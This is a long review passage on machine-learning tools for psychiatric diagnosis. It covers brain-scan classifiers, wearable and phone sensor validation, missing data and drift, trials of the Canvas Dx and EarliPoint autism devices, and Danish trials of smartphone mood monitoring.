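ComBat may also remove some real differences between patients and controls, as Belov and colleagues acknowledge. But overcorrection can't explain the poor results at unseen sites, because they were about as bad without ComBat. Differences between hospitals can't be the whole explanation either, because accuracy was still only 50% to 55% when the researchers trained and tested within one large cohort from a single site.

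Belov and colleagues used fairly simple models and averaged their measurements over large brain regions, which might have hidden finer patterns. Goya-Maldonado and colleagues addressed both limitations with a larger ENIGMA sample of 2,772 patients and 4,240 controls. They measured the thickness, folding and curvature of the cortex at about 75,000 points per person, then converted these into images for DenseNet, a deep-learning network designed to recognise pictures. They compared DenseNet with a support vector machine, a simpler model. The table gives balanced accuracies without ComBat.

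| Study and model | Sites mixed | Whole sites held out |
|---|---|---|
| Belov and colleagues, best of eight models | 64% | 53% |
| Goya-Maldonado and colleagues, support vector machine | 55% | 53% |
| Goya-Maldonado and colleagues, DenseNet | 58% | 51% |

The 2025 sample includes 1,133 people from the research project behind the Winter study, so these results aren't fully independent. The overlap also helps show whether Winter's models could have relied on scanner differences to identify patients. In the data ENIGMA received, patients made up 44% of participants at each of the project's two sites, so knowing which scanner was used would have barely helped a model identify them.

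Bipolar disorder seems slightly easier to detect from brain scans. *Using structural MRI to identify bipolar disorders*, an ENIGMA study of 853 patients and 2,167 controls, reports 65% accuracy with data from 13 cohorts mixed together and 59% on cohorts held out of training. Accuracy within single cohorts ranged from 45% to 81%, so a team with access only to the best cohort could have published the 81% figure in good faith.

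### Predicting ADHD without scans

Information unrelated to participants' brains can also improve a model's performance. In 2011 the ADHD-200 Global Competition invited teams to diagnose attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD) from resting-state scans. The organisers supplied data from 776 children and young people at several sites, and tested the entries on another 197. Each entry had to classify people as healthy controls or as having one of two subtypes of ADHD.

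In *ADHD-200 Global Competition*, Brown, Sidhu and colleagues (2012) describe how their team got the highest score of the 21 teams without using the scans. Their model used only site, age, sex, handedness and IQ scores, and it was right 62.5% of the time. The team had tried many ways of analysing the scans, but none did as well in the team's own tests.

Differences between the groups made this possible. Among the 668 training participants with good scans, 82% of those with the combined subtype of ADHD were boys, compared with 52% of the controls. The controls also had higher average IQ scores. All of the about 106 participants from two of the sites were healthy, so the site alone was enough to classify about one in six training participants. This clue was unreliable in the test data, where about four of the nine participants from one of those sites had ADHD.

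The top-scoring model wasn't a useful diagnostic tool either. In the 171 test cases whose diagnoses the organisers later released, it was right 64% of the time, while calling everyone healthy would have been right 55% of the time. Its result is more useful as a benchmark for imaging research, because brain scans also contain information about age and sex. A scan-based model therefore has to beat one like this to show that the scan adds anything.

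### A marker that held up at new sites

The best contrary evidence comes from a Japanese study, *Generalizable brain network markers of major depressive disorder across multiple imaging sites* (Yamashita, Sakai and colleagues, 2020). The researchers trained a model on resting-state scans from 713 people at four sites, 149 of whom had depression. They measured 71,631 connections between brain regions and found only 25 to be consistently important using LASSO, a method that discards features that contribute little.

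The team took unusual care to correct for differences between scanners. Nine healthy men travelled between 12 sites and had about 50 scans each. Their brains changed little between visits, so most of the consistent differences between sites must have come from the machines, and the researchers could subtract them.

They then tested the model on 521 people from five other sites, four in Japan and one abroad. Accuracy was 66% ("approximately 70%" in the abstract) and the AUC was 0.74, both the same as in the original sample. Sensitivity was 72% and specificity 61%. Performance didn't differ clearly between the five sites, and the team found no sign that age, sex or head movement explained the model's performance.

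This is a successful external validation, which few psychiatric models have achieved. It doesn't conflict much with the German results. With 521 people, the margin of error is about four percentage points, so the true figure could be close to Winter's 62%. Both studies also got their best results from resting-state scans, whereas the ENIGMA depression studies used only brain structure. Belov and colleagues cite a multi-site resting-state study with an accuracy of 81.5%, so the limit is less certain for functional scans than for structural ones.

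No travelling participants had been scanned at the five test sites, so Yamashita and colleagues adjusted the scans from those sites with ComBat, which improved the marker's accuracy. ComBat uses scans from a group of people to estimate what is typical of a machine, so a new hospital would have to scan such a group before it could apply the same adjustment to its first patient.

A simulation in the paper suggests that the marker could be more consistent than clinicians. The model's output varied less between scans of the same person than clinicians' judgements would vary if their kappa were 0.28. As with the German correction, that kappa is too low to represent structured interviews. The repeat scans also came only from the nine healthy men, and the model wrongly labelled them as depressed in about 15% of scans on average.

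A more serious problem for diagnosis is that the marker isn't specific to depression. When the researchers applied it to 154 people with schizophrenia, it labelled 76% of them as depressed, slightly more than the 72% of depressed patients it identified in the main test. It also labelled 55% of people with autism as depressed. Yamashita and colleagues interpret the schizophrenia result as a possible sign of shared biology, but a positive result would not help a psychiatrist decide whether a patient has depression or schizophrenia.

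The paper acknowledges this limitation, noting that experienced clinicians can tell depression from good health fairly easily but that distinguishing it from bipolar disorder is much harder. It presents the marker mainly as a way to study depression and guide the choice of treatment.

Several of them have since moved towards clinical use. Okada, Sakai and colleagues (2023), in *Examining the usefulness of the brain network marker program using fMRI*, set out the protocol for a non-randomised study of such a program for diagnosing depression and sorting patients into subgroups. The team includes a Kyoto company, XNef, and several local mental health clinics. There is a precedent for using such tools, as Japan's health insurance already covers one brain measurement in psychiatry, near-infrared spectroscopy. But a study protocol is a much earlier step than regulatory approval.

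### Average differences and individual patients

The brains of people with psychiatric disorders may still differ from other people's. The Brain & Behavior Research Foundation's *Large Machine-Learning Study Searches for Diagnostic Biomarkers in Major Depressive Disorder* (2023) describes a study in which the thalamus, a relay centre deep in the brain, was more strongly connected to other areas in people with depression. But the study found no marker that could predict the illness across its varied patients.

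Both findings can be true because a difference between averages can be certain and still very small. *ENIGMA and global neuroscience* summarises a comparison of 1,837 adults with bipolar disorder and 2,582 controls. Parts of the cortex were up to 0.29 standard deviations thinner in the patients. In a sample of that size, the largest difference is more than nine times its standard error, so chance does not credibly explain it.

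Suppose a clinician used one of those measurements to make a diagnosis, with the threshold halfway between the two groups' averages. If thickness is normally distributed with the same spread in both groups, the sensitivity and specificity would each be 56%. Scanning another 10,000 people would make the estimate of the average difference more precise, but it wouldn't reduce the overlap between the groups. For a sensitivity and specificity of 80%, the averages would have to be 1.7 standard deviations apart, almost six times as far apart as they are.

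Machine learning could in principle close that gap by combining many weak measurements. If 34 measurements each differed between the groups by 0.29 standard deviations and were independent of one another within each group, the best combination would reach 80% accuracy. But 0.29 is among the largest differences found in that comparison, and measurements from the same brain tend to be related, so each new one adds less than the last.

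## Engineering tests of sensors, software and missing data

The retests of phone and imaging models covered each model as a whole, so a poor result doesn't show which part failed. If a depression model does badly in a new city, it may have learned a pattern that doesn't hold there, or the new users' phones may have stopped recording at night. Engineers reduce this uncertainty by testing each part before the complete system.

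### Three steps from sensor to illness

*Verification, analytical validation, and clinical validation (V3)* (Goldsack, Coravos and colleagues, 2020) sets out a sequence of tests for products that turn sensor data into health measures. Verification checks that the sensor records a physical signal correctly. Analytical validation checks that the software uses this signal to correctly measure the behaviour or body function it claims to measure, such as sleep. Clinical validation checks that this measure identifies or predicts a meaningful state, such as depression, in the people the product is for.

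Wristbands, for example, can estimate sleep duration. Most sense movement with an accelerometer and the pulse with a light that shines into the skin. Engineers can verify the accelerometer by putting the band on a shaking table with a known acceleration and comparing the readings. They set the pass mark beforehand, such as an error of no more than 0.02 g, and state the temperatures, humidity and battery levels at which the band must meet it.

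A developer who buys consumer wristbands usually can't repeat this test, because many manufacturers don't release raw sensor readings. Published verification is rare. *Digital Health Technologies for Alzheimer’s Disease and Related Dementias*, a 2024 survey of dementia technologies, found that 69% of the evidence covered clinical validation and 34% analytical validation, while only three papers reported verification.

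### A night in the sleep laboratory

For analytical validation, researchers compare the wristband's estimate of sleep with polysomnography, an overnight recording of brain activity, eye movements and muscle tone. *A performance validation of six commercial wrist-worn wearable sleep-tracking devices* (Schyvens, Peters and colleagues, 2025) reports this comparison for 62 adults in Antwerp, some of whom had suspected sleep apnoea. Each wore two to four devices for one night.

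| Device | Average error in sleep time | Range expected to hold 95% of errors | Nights with lost data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fitbit Sense | +6 min | −125 to +137 min | 8 of 45 |
| Fitbit Charge 5 | +11 min | −70 to +93 min | 4 of 43 |
| Apple Watch Series 8 | +20 min | −38 to +78 min | 15 of 35 |
| Whoop 4.0 | +24 min | −101 to +150 min | 5 of 45 |
| Garmin Vivosmart 4 | +38 min | −83 to +160 min | 18 of 43 |
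| Withings Scanwatch | +40 min | −93 to +172 min | 0 of 41 |

The Fitbit Sense has the smallest average error, but only because its large errors in each direction nearly cancel out. The Apple Watch is more accurate for a single night, but it lost data on 15 of 35 nights, even though staff had charged and synced every device.

All six devices recognised more than 90% of sleep but only 29% to 52% of the time people lay awake. The Garmin recorded an average of 4 minutes awake after people first fell asleep, when the true figure was 42. This is a weakness in a depression tool because lying awake at night is a common symptom.

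If the errors are random, averaging over 14 nights would narrow the Fitbit Charge 5's range of error from −70 to +93 minutes down to about −11 to +33 minutes. Averaging won't help if the band mistakes a particular person's lying still for sleep every night. The Antwerp study recorded only one night per person, so it can't show how much of the error recurs in this way.

Accuracy also depends on who wears the watch. *Performance of the Verily Study Watch for measuring sleep compared to polysomnography* reports that another watch detected 70% of waking time and overestimated sleep by 14 minutes, but the 41 adults tested had neither sleep apnoea nor insomnia. Spoormaker and Blaskovich (2025), in *Wearables as Translational Physiomarkers and Clinical Endpoints in Insomnia Research*, warn that manufacturers often train their algorithms on small samples of healthy people, which makes the algorithms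 inaccurate for people with disordered sleep. Schyvens and colleagues list movement, skin pigmentation, tissue thickness, light and temperature among the things that can also disturb the pulse sensor.

Errors that differ between patients and healthy people are especially harmful. *Multimodal Sleep Measurement and Alignment Analysis in Outpatients With Major Depressive Episode* (Mahir, Luong and colleagues, 2025) compared a research wristband, a bed sensor and phone locking over two weeks in Finnish homes. For patients, the average waking time differed by 35 minutes between the wristband and the bed sensor, and by 79 minutes between the wristband and the phone. For healthy controls, the differences were small. The study didn't record brain activity, so it can't show which device was right. But a model trained on data from one of these devices could separate patients from controls partly by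 that device's errors, and then fail when a clinic used another device.

### From sleep to depression

*Comparing self reported and physiological sleep quality from consumer devices* (2025) provides evidence on clinical validation. Akre, Cohen and colleagues followed 249 people, most of them with moderate or severe depression, for 13 weeks. They then trained models to detect 14 symptoms from either Apple Watch and iPhone sleep data or answers to a sleep questionnaire.

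| Symptom | AUC from devices | AUC from sleep questionnaire |
|---|---|---|
| Trouble falling or staying asleep | 0.52 | 0.87 |
| Sleeping too much | 0.57 | 0.75 |
| Feeling down or depressed | 0.57 | 0.74 |
| Little interest in sex | 0.57 | 0.67 |

With device data, only sleeping too much and low interest in sex could be detected better than chance. The comparison favours the questionnaire, because people filled it in on the same day as the symptom scale and both ask about trouble sleeping. But the device results are poor even without that comparison, perhaps partly because nearly everyone in the study was unwell, which left few healthy sleepers for contrast. On this evidence, a watch can track large changes in how long people sleep but reveal very little about whether they are depressed.

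### iPhones and Android phones

Developers of a tool that runs on people's own phones need to test every sensor on at least Android phones and iPhones. Sahoo, Shende and colleagues (2025), in *Cross-platform Prediction of Depression Treatment Outcome Using Location Sensory Data on Smartphones*, collected location data from patients starting a new drug treatment for depression. Their app recorded an Android phone's position every 10 minutes. Apple doesn't let apps collect data on a schedule like this, so on iPhones the app recorded a position only after the owner had moved a certain distance, between 50 metres and a mile.

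No week of data from either Android phones or iPhones was complete. The team filled some gaps using the Wi-Fi networks each phone had joined, which raised the share of weeks with at least 2,000 minutes of location data from 34% to 76% on Android and from 11% to 73.5% on iPhone. They still had to drop 17 of 83 patients. Models trained on data from both systems together predicted improvement better after the team adjusted the features to have similar averages, spreads and correlations on both.

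Phone type can also act as a false clue, as the scanner did in brain imaging. Based on clinicians' ratings, 42% of the iPhone weeks were classified as "improved", compared with 19% of the Android weeks. Labeling every iPhone owner improved and every Android owner not improved would give a balanced accuracy of about 61% without any location data.

A model could easily detect this clue. *Comparative Assessment of Multimodal Sensor Data Quality* (Halabi, Selvarajan and colleagues, 2024) examined data from 3,000 Americans' phones and identified the phone type with up to 98% accuracy using only measures of data quality, such as noise and gaps. Black participants made up 18% of the Android users but only 6% of the iPhone users, so a fault on one system would affect some groups more than others.

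Studies disagree about whether iPhones or Android phones lose more data. Halabi and colleagues found that the typical share of missing GPS points was 99% on iPhones and 42% on Android phones, whereas *Sociodemographic characteristics of missing data in digital phenotyping*, an analysis of six earlier studies, found that iPhones lost less. Some of the disagreement comes from how missing data is defined. Halabi and colleagues counted gaps against each phone's most common recording interval, so a phone that records in short bursts appears to lose a lot of data even if it is working as intended. Developers therefore have to measure the losses with the actual app.

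Some researchers avoid the problem by using only one operating system. In *Prospective observational study on behavioral monitoring*, a 2026 protocol for a depression study, the app runs only on Android, so the 88 patients with iPhones (43.6%) supply wearable data but no phone data. Healthy participants must have Android phones, so every iPhone owner in the wearable data is a patient, and any sign of an iPhone in those data would identify the wearer as a patient.

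### Gaps in the data

Continuous GPS can empty a phone's battery within 10 hours, according to *Integrating digital health technologies for ecological validity in computational psychiatry* (Putica, Yurtbasi and Khanna, 2025), so developers limit how long it runs. The app in *Exploring the predictive capacity of smartphone-based digital phenotyping* (2026) switched sensors on for 90 seconds and then off for 810, which gives about six minutes of location data an hour.

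The phone's power saving can cut this further. *Smartphone sensors for evaluating COVID-19 fear in patients with cancer* (2024) lists battery optimisation, withdrawn permissions and deletion of the app among the reasons data stopped arriving. Researchers monitored only 107 of the 202 patients for at least two weeks. When patients didn't use their phones, the app kept sending the same coordinates, which a depression model could count as never leaving home. Halabi and colleagues cite a review in which missing GPS and accelerometer data rose by 19% after three days without use of the app, so passive sensing still needs some cooperation from patients.

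People also drop out quickly. By day 14 in *Digital Phenotyping for Adolescent Mental Health* (2025), 36 of 103 users were still supplying passive data and 14 were still answering questions. Research teams can limit such losses by following up with participants, as staff did for the *EmoPhone* (2026) dataset. They checked uploads every two or three days and contacted anyone whose data weren't arriving. A clinic would need to pay someone to do the same, or expect less data than the study had.

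Gaps in the data are often related to illness, but the direction varies. *Passive Monitoring for Detecting Hypomanic Symptoms in Bipolar Disorder* (2026) reports that participants went without their wearable for a median of 20% of the follow-up period. They missed 8% of daily mood ratings when they had symptoms of elevated mood and 24% when they were well. *Digital Markers for Passive Remote Monitoring of Bipolar Disorder* (2026) describes work that found the opposite pattern in people with obsessive-compulsive disorder, who were more likely to recharge their devices when their symptoms were mild. A model that treats missing data as a warning sign could therefore work for one condition and mislead clinicians about another.

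The amount of missing data also differs between social groups. The analysis of six studies found more missing accelerometer data among Black participants, and *Within- and Between-Individual Compliance in Mobile Health* (2025) found more missing smartwatch data among people in paid work.

Leaving out people with too little data inflates sensitivity, as leaving out indeterminate results did for Kintsugi's voice tool. If only 60% of depressed people supply enough data and a tool flags 80% of those, its reported sensitivity is 80%, but it finds only 48% of all depressed people. Readers often can't correct for this because few studies report how much data was missing, as *A systematic review of passive data for remote monitoring* (2025) found for psychosis.

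### Writing down the operating conditions

Bakker, Barge and colleagues (2025), in *V3+ extends the V3 framework to ensure user-centricity and scalability*, add a fourth component, usability validation. For this, developers write down who will use the product, where, when and how, then list what could go wrong and try to design the product to prevent those problems. They cite a Parkinson's disease study in which tremor data were missing for half of the participants because someone had accidentally switched off a permission.

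The same approach can produce a list of operating conditions for a depression tool. Suppose a tool uses a phone, a wristband and a short voice recording, and its developer claims 80% sensitivity and 80% specificity. The pass marks below are illustrative, and a real developer would have to set and justify them before testing.

| Variation | Test | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|
| Phone model | 100 people carry an iPhone and an Android phone for two weeks | Same result on both for at least 95 people |
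| Software update | 100 people wear an old and an updated wristband for two weeks | Average sleep within 10 minutes, and same result for at least 98 people |
| Battery saver or lost permission | Testers switch each setting partway through | Warning within 48 hours, and no score from fewer than 10 days of data |
| Phone left at home | Testers leave it on a table on set days | Tool marks at least 90% of those days as missing |
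| Shift work | Night workers have a structured interview | Sensitivity and specificity both reliably above 70% |
| Physical illness | Patients with chronic pain or heart failure have the interview | Sensitivity and specificity both reliably above 70% |
| Medication | People use the tool before and after starting a beta blocker for blood pressure | At most 5 more people flagged per 100 |
| Language and accent | Speakers of each language and main accent have the interview | Sensitivity and specificity both reliably above 70% in every group |
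| Noisy room | Engineers add traffic and café noise to 200 recordings | Tool accepts at least 80%, and gives the same result for 95% of those |
| User who wants to look well or ill | Volunteers use the tool normally, then try to change the result | At most 10% succeed |

Existing research supports several of these rows. Lago (2024) notes in *A Comprehensive Review of Computational Models for Longitudinal Wearable Sensor Data Analysis* that estimates of the body clock may be less accurate for shift workers. Putica and colleagues cite speech recognition error rates of 35% for Black speakers and 19% for white speakers. They also cite a finding by Adler and colleagues that moving around more was associated with better mental health among employed people but worse mental health among people on disability benefits.

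Comparing results from two phones carried by the same person, or from a recording with and without added noise, requires no diagnoses. These tests show only whether the result stays the same, and a tool can be consistently wrong. The tests in the rows with interviews measure accuracy and need far more people. If "reliably above 70%" means that the whole 95% confidence interval is above 70%, a tool with a true sensitivity of 80% needs about 125 depressed night workers for a four-in-five chance of passing. With 60, it would fail about half the time.

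A tool that fails a row may still be useful. If it fails for night workers, for example, the developer can exclude them from its intended use and have the app ask about working hours before it gives a result. Testing each row separately can also miss failures that occur only when conditions combine. Ten conditions that are each present or absent can combine in 1,024 ways, so the developer has to choose the most likely combinations to test, such as a night worker with chronic pain and an old phone.

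### Drift

The results of these tests apply only to the phones, software and users of the time. Drift is the gradual or sudden loss of accuracy when any of these change and the model doesn't. *From Packets to Patterns* (2026) reports about 100 changes a month, on Android alone, to the interfaces through which apps collect data. It also says that privacy rules on Android and iOS have cut off signals that earlier studies used.

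Even an update that makes a sensor more accurate can cause a diagnostic tool to wrongly flag more people. Suppose a wristband overestimates sleep by 40 minutes, as the Withings did on average, and a tool flags anyone who appears to sleep less than 390 minutes a night. If people without depression have a measured average of 435 minutes and a standard deviation of 60, the tool wrongly flags 23% of them. If an update then corrects the overestimate, their measured average falls to 395 minutes and the tool flags 47%, although nobody's sleep has changed.

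Changes in habits can have the same effect, as the fall in students' steps during the pandemic showed. Season may matter too. In Finland, Mahir and colleagues found that the devices' sleep measurements agreed more closely when the days were longer, so a tool that passes its tests in June could do worse in December.

A developer can detect many sensor, software and missing-data problems without new diagnoses. The developer can run stored sensor data through each new version of the software and check that the results match. A few testers can also wear old and updated devices at the same time before the update reaches patients. For each phone model and software version, the developer can track the share of missing data and the average of each feature.

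The share of people the tool flags is worth tracking too. If it normally flags 20% of 1,000 new users a week, chance alone will rarely move that figure outside the range of 16% to 24%. A jump only among people with the updated software suggests that the update is responsible, while a jump on every device suggests a change in habits or in who is using the tool.

Some drift leaves all these figures unchanged. Suppose 100 of 1,000 users are depressed, and the tool flags 80 of them and 120 others. A year later, it flags 50 of the 100 depressed users and 150 others. It still flags 200 people, but its sensitivity has fallen from 80% to 50%. To catch this, the developer could give the PHQ-9 to a random sample of users every few months, including people the tool did not flag. The questionnaire is less accurate than an interview, but if its results and the tool's increasingly disagreed, the developer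 would know that interviews were needed.

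## Prospective diagnostic trials and randomised trials of clinical use

A tool that passes every test of its sensors and software can still misdiagnose patients, and even accurate results may not benefit them. Researchers study accuracy and benefit separately. In a prospective diagnostic trial, they enrol patients in advance, run a fixed version of the tool on them and compare its results with expert diagnoses. In a randomised trial, they randomly assign patients to care with or without the tool and compare the groups' outcomes. The most thorough diagnostic trials have been in autism, while most of the randomised trials have been in bipolar disorder.

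### Canvas Dx

Canvas Dx is software from the US company Cognoa that helps doctors diagnose or rule out autism in children aged 18 to 72 months. A parent answers a short questionnaire and uploads two home videos, which trained analysts score. A doctor answers another 13 or 15 questions. A machine-learning model then combines all the answers and gives a result of positive, negative or indeterminate.

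Megerian, Dey and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluation of an artificial intelligence-based medical device for diagnosis of autism*, report the device's pivotal study, the main trial that a company submits to a regulator. Some of the researchers worked for Cognoa. Fourteen sites in six US states enrolled 711 children from the group the tool is meant for, those who had no diagnosis yet but whose parents or doctors were worried about their development.

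A specialist examined each child and made a diagnosis using DSM-5 criteria. A second specialist independently reviewed the child's history and a video of part of the examination, and a third settled any disagreement. The parents, analysts and doctors who supplied the tool's inputs could not see one another's answers or the tool's result.

Only 425 children completed the study, partly because the pandemic closed nine of the sites. These children were similar to the full group in age, sex and family background, but their symptoms may have differed.

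| Result from Canvas Dx | Autism | Another developmental or behavioural condition | Neither | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 63 | 15 | 0 | 78 |
| Indeterminate | 58 | 206 | 26 | 290 |
| Negative | 1 | 42 | 14 | 57 |
| Total | 122 | 263 | 40 | 425 |

The results were good, but they apply only to the 135 children (32%) who got a definite answer. In this group, sensitivity was 98.4% (63 of 64) and specificity 78.9% (56 of 71). The positive predictive value was 80.8% and the negative predictive value 98.3%. All 15 children with false-positive results had another condition, and in a third of these cases one of the specialists had diagnosed autism.

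### How declining to answer raises accuracy

Almost any model becomes more accurate if it gives results only when its confidence is high. Suppose a model's scores average 0 in people without the condition and 1.5 in people with it, and are normally distributed in each group with a standard deviation of 1. With a single threshold at 0.75, sensitivity and specificity are both 77%. The table shows what happens if the developers withhold results for scores close to that threshold.

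| Scores that get no answer | People who get an answer | Sensitivity and specificity among them | Share of all ill people flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 77% | 77% |
| 0.25 to 1.25 | 70% | 85% | 60% |
| −0.25 to 1.75 | 44% | 91% | 40% |
| −0.75 to 2.25 | 24% | 95% | 23% |

The model is the same in every row. Its reported sensitivity rises from 77% to 95%, while the share of ill people it detects falls from 77% to 23%.

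Cognoa made this trade-off deliberately. It agreed with the FDA that the positive predictive value had to exceed 65% and the negative predictive value 85%, then chose thresholds that met both targets in its development data. Megerian and colleagues calculate that without the indeterminate option, sensitivity would have been 51.6% and specificity 18.5%. That calculation exaggerates the benefit of abstaining because it counts every child without a result as an error. Tossing a coin for each of these 290 children would have given a sensitivity of about 75% and a specificity of about 57%.

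If a clinic used this version of the tool on 100 similar children, about 18 would get a positive result and 13 a negative one. The other 68 or so would get an indeterminate result and still need a specialist. The tool could therefore remove up to a third of referrals, which would be useful where families wait a year or more. But an indeterminate result isn't reassuring, because one in five of the children who got one in the trial had autism, which would be about 14 of these 68.

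Megerian and colleagues present abstention as a way of identifying complex cases, noting that 91% of the children with indeterminate results had at least one developmental or behavioural condition, but the proportion was the same among all the children in the study. The tool also gave no answer for 26 of the 40 children who had no condition, so some of its uncertainty must come from the model rather than from the complexity of the child.

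The proportion of children who get a definite answer has since risen. Cognoa adjusted the thresholds in 2023 to produce more definite answers, according to *Compact subsets of autism screening items predict clinical diagnoses*. *Digital Mental Health*, a 2026 review of FDA-authorised products, cites an analysis of ordinary use in which 63% of 254 children got a definite answer. The positive predictive value was 92.4% and the negative predictive value was 97.6%. Giving more children a definite answer would normally reduce accuracy, so a different mix of children may explain part of the improvement.

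*Integration of an FDA-Authorized Digital Autism Diagnostic Tool* (Resnik, Lane and Turnacioglu, 2026) describes a different mix of children. Two-thirds of its 28 patients, seen at a specialist clinic in Washington, DC, were autistic. The tool gave a definite result for 79% of the children. Among those children, it flagged 16 of the 17 who were autistic and ruled out autism in 4 of the 5 who were not. Five children are too few to estimate specificity precisely, and the 95% confidence interval runs from 38% to 96%.

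The current version also sorts indeterminate results into low, moderate and high likelihood. Resnik and colleagues report that 5%, 25% and 35% of the children in these respective categories had autism in Cognoa's development data. Since 27% of all the children in those data were autistic, a low result is quite informative, but a high one adds little.

### EarliPoint

EarliPoint, the other device authorised in the United States as an aid to autism diagnosis, tracks where toddlers look while they watch videos of social scenes. *Development and Replication of Objective Measurements of Social Visual Engagement* (2023) describes the developers' first two double-blind studies of the method, in children aged 16 to 30 months. In the first study, of 719 children, sensitivity was 81.9% and specificity 89.9% compared with expert diagnosis. In the second, of 370 children, they were 80.6% and 82.3%.

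The pivotal study also compared the device with blinded expert diagnosis. *Digital Mental Health* gives a sensitivity of 71.0% and a specificity of 80.7% for the study's 475 children. For the 335 children whose diagnosis the experts were certain of, they were 78.0% and 85.4%. If autism was about as common among the other 140 children as among these 335, the device's sensitivity for them would have been about 54% and its specificity about 69%.

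EarliPoint's figures for all 475 children are more useful for planning in a clinic than its higher figures for children whom experts found easy to diagnose, because a doctor can't tell in advance which children those will be. With Canvas Dx, a doctor can see which children got no answer and refer them.

Of all the autistic children in each study, EarliPoint flagged 71% and Canvas Dx flagged 52%. Canvas Dx has the higher reported sensitivity, at 98% against 71%, because that figure leaves out the children for whom it gave no result. It wrongly flagged 5% of the children without autism, compared with 19% for EarliPoint. The comparison is rough because the children differed in age and in how they reached the studies, but it shows why readers need to know how many patients got no result before they compare two sensitivities.

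Eye tracking has practical limits too. *Early Detection Methods for Autism Spectrum Disorder*, a 2026 review, reports that poor calibration, uncooperative children and differences in hardware can affect the results. It recommends using eye tracking to supplement clinical diagnosis, not replace it.

### Why success in autism does not carry over to depression

Autism usually lasts for life, so a home video and a specialist's examination a month later concern the same condition. A depressive episode may begin or end between the two assessments. Canvas Dx also relies on behaviour that defines autism, with questions about eye contact, pretend play and repetitive movements, which a specialist would also assess. A phone tool for depression infers mood from less direct evidence, such as how far someone travels. The closest equivalent to Canvas Dx for depression would be a symptom questionnaire like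 the PHQ-9, which doctors already have.

Better agreement among experts is probably not the explanation. The first two specialists in the Canvas Dx study agreed on 79% of children. If each diagnosed autism in about 29% of the children, they would have agreed on 59% by chance, which gives a kappa of about 0.49. The pooled kappa for structured interviews about depression is higher, at about 0.64. The Canvas Dx study handled disagreements by using up to three specialists per child, and a depression study could do the same.

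Kintsugi has run a pivotal study of its voice tool, but much of the research on voice and depression is at an earlier stage. In *The VOICE-DEP study protocol*, Zabalza-Zudaire, Sayar-Beristain and colleagues (2026) plan a pilot that will record 25 patients with moderate or severe depression and 50 people with no psychiatric history. Its comparison group is healthy, whereas both autism devices were tested on patients whose diagnosis a doctor might be unsure about.

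### The Danish trials of phone monitoring

None of these diagnostic studies tested whether patients benefit. The longest series of randomised trials on that question comes from Copenhagen, where researchers developed a monitoring app for people with bipolar disorder. Patients used it daily to record their mood, sleep, medication and other details, and later versions also collected phone data such as step counts and location. A nurse reviewed the data and contacted patients who seemed to be getting worse.

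In these trials, nurses read patients' own reports of their mood instead of relying on an AI diagnosis. This should be easier, because such reports give more direct information than an algorithm's guesses from patients' movements. If acting on the reports doesn't help, acting on less accurate guesses is unlikely to do better, except perhaps for patients who stop reporting when they become ill.

*Daily electronic self-monitoring in bipolar disorder using smartphones* (Faurholt-Jepsen, Frost and colleagues, 2015) describes the first trial, MONARCA I. *The effect of smartphone-based monitoring on illness activity in bipolar disorder* (2019) covers MONARCA II, which followed. The two RADMIS trials, one in bipolar disorder and one in depression, enrolled people who had just left a psychiatric hospital and added cognitive behavioural therapy exercises to the app, as described in their protocol,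 *Reducing the rate and duration of Re-ADMISsions* (2017). *The effect of smartphone-based monitoring and treatment on the rate and duration* (Tønning, Faurholt-Jepsen and colleagues, 2021) reports the depression trial.

| Trial | Patients | Comparison | Main outcome | Result with the app |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MONARCA I | 78 with bipolar disorder | Ordinary use of a phone, 6 months | Depressive and manic symptoms | No significant difference |
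| MONARCA II | 129 with bipolar disorder | Standard treatment, 9 months | Depressive and manic symptoms | No significant difference |
| RADMIS, bipolar disorder | 98 leaving hospital | Standard treatment, 6 months | Rate and length of readmissions | No significant difference |
| RADMIS, depression | 120 leaving hospital | Standard treatment, 6 months | Time to readmission and its length | No significant difference |

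Some of these null results are more informative than others. In MONARCA II, depression scores averaged 0.61 points higher with the app, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.77 points lower to 2.00 points higher. A 0.77-point improvement is small on a scale that runs to 52 points, so a worthwhile average improvement is unlikely. The RADMIS trial in bipolar disorder was much less conclusive. The readmission rate with the app was 1.05 times the rate without it, with a confidence interval from 0.54 to 1.91, so the app could have nearly halved readmissions or nearly doubled them. The trial also lost more than half of its comparison group to dropout, compared with 22% of the app group.

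Some findings suggested harm. In MONARCA I, depression scores averaged 2.02 points higher with the app, just short of statistical significance (*p* = 0.066). In MONARCA II, app users had a higher risk of depressive episodes and a lower risk of manic ones. One possible explanation is that rating a low mood every day draws attention to it. But this pattern did not recur in RADMIS, where patients with bipolar disorder had no more depression with the app and slightly higher mania scores.

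*Mood Monitoring, Mood Tracking, and Ambulatory Assessment Interventions* (Astill Wright, Shajan and colleagues, 2026) pooled eight trials of mood monitoring with 1,230 participants, including the first three Danish trials in bipolar disorder. It found no effect on depression in bipolar disorder and a small, statistically non-significant reduction in mania. The early signs of harm therefore look more like chance than a general effect, although some patients say that monitoring lowers their mood.

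Some self-reported outcomes also suggested a benefit. App users reported better quality of life and less stress in MONARCA II, less stress in the bipolar RADMIS trial and a greater sense of recovery in the depression trial. But they knew they had the app and a nurse's support, which may have influenced their answers. Clinicians' ratings of depression showed no such improvement.

### Trials of clinical feedback and alerts

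The earlier trials could not separate the app's effect from the nurse's. *The effect of smartphone-based monitoring and treatment including clinical feedback* (Faurholt-Jepsen, Kyster and colleagues, 2023) describes the plan for SmartBipolar, a trial designed to do so. The trial assigned 201 patients to the full app with feedback from clinicians, the same app without feedback, or daily mood ratings alone.

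In March 2026, Faurholt-Jepsen, Risom and colleagues reported in *The effect of smartphone-based monitoring and treatment including clinical feedback* that they found no difference between groups in the main outcome, how much patients' moods fluctuated over six months. The estimated difference was 0, with a confidence interval from −0.16 to 0.16. Quality of life and stress did not differ either. Since every group used a phone to record mood, the trial can't show whether recording mood helps. It suggests that adding clinicians' feedback made little difference for patients who were already getting specialist care.

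*Effectiveness of smartphone-based ambulatory assessment (SBAA-BD)* (Mühlbauer, Bauer and colleagues, 2018) sets out the protocol for a German trial of alerts sent to doctors. All 180 planned participants have bipolar disorder and use the same phone monitoring. When the data of someone in the intervention group cross a preset threshold, the software alerts their doctor, who must contact them and discuss whether they need treatment. In the comparison group, crossing the threshold triggers nothing, according to Veeva's trial listing, *smartphone based ambulatory assessment of early warning signs*. Any difference between the groups would therefore be due to the alerts and the doctors' responses, but the trial's results do not appear to have been published.

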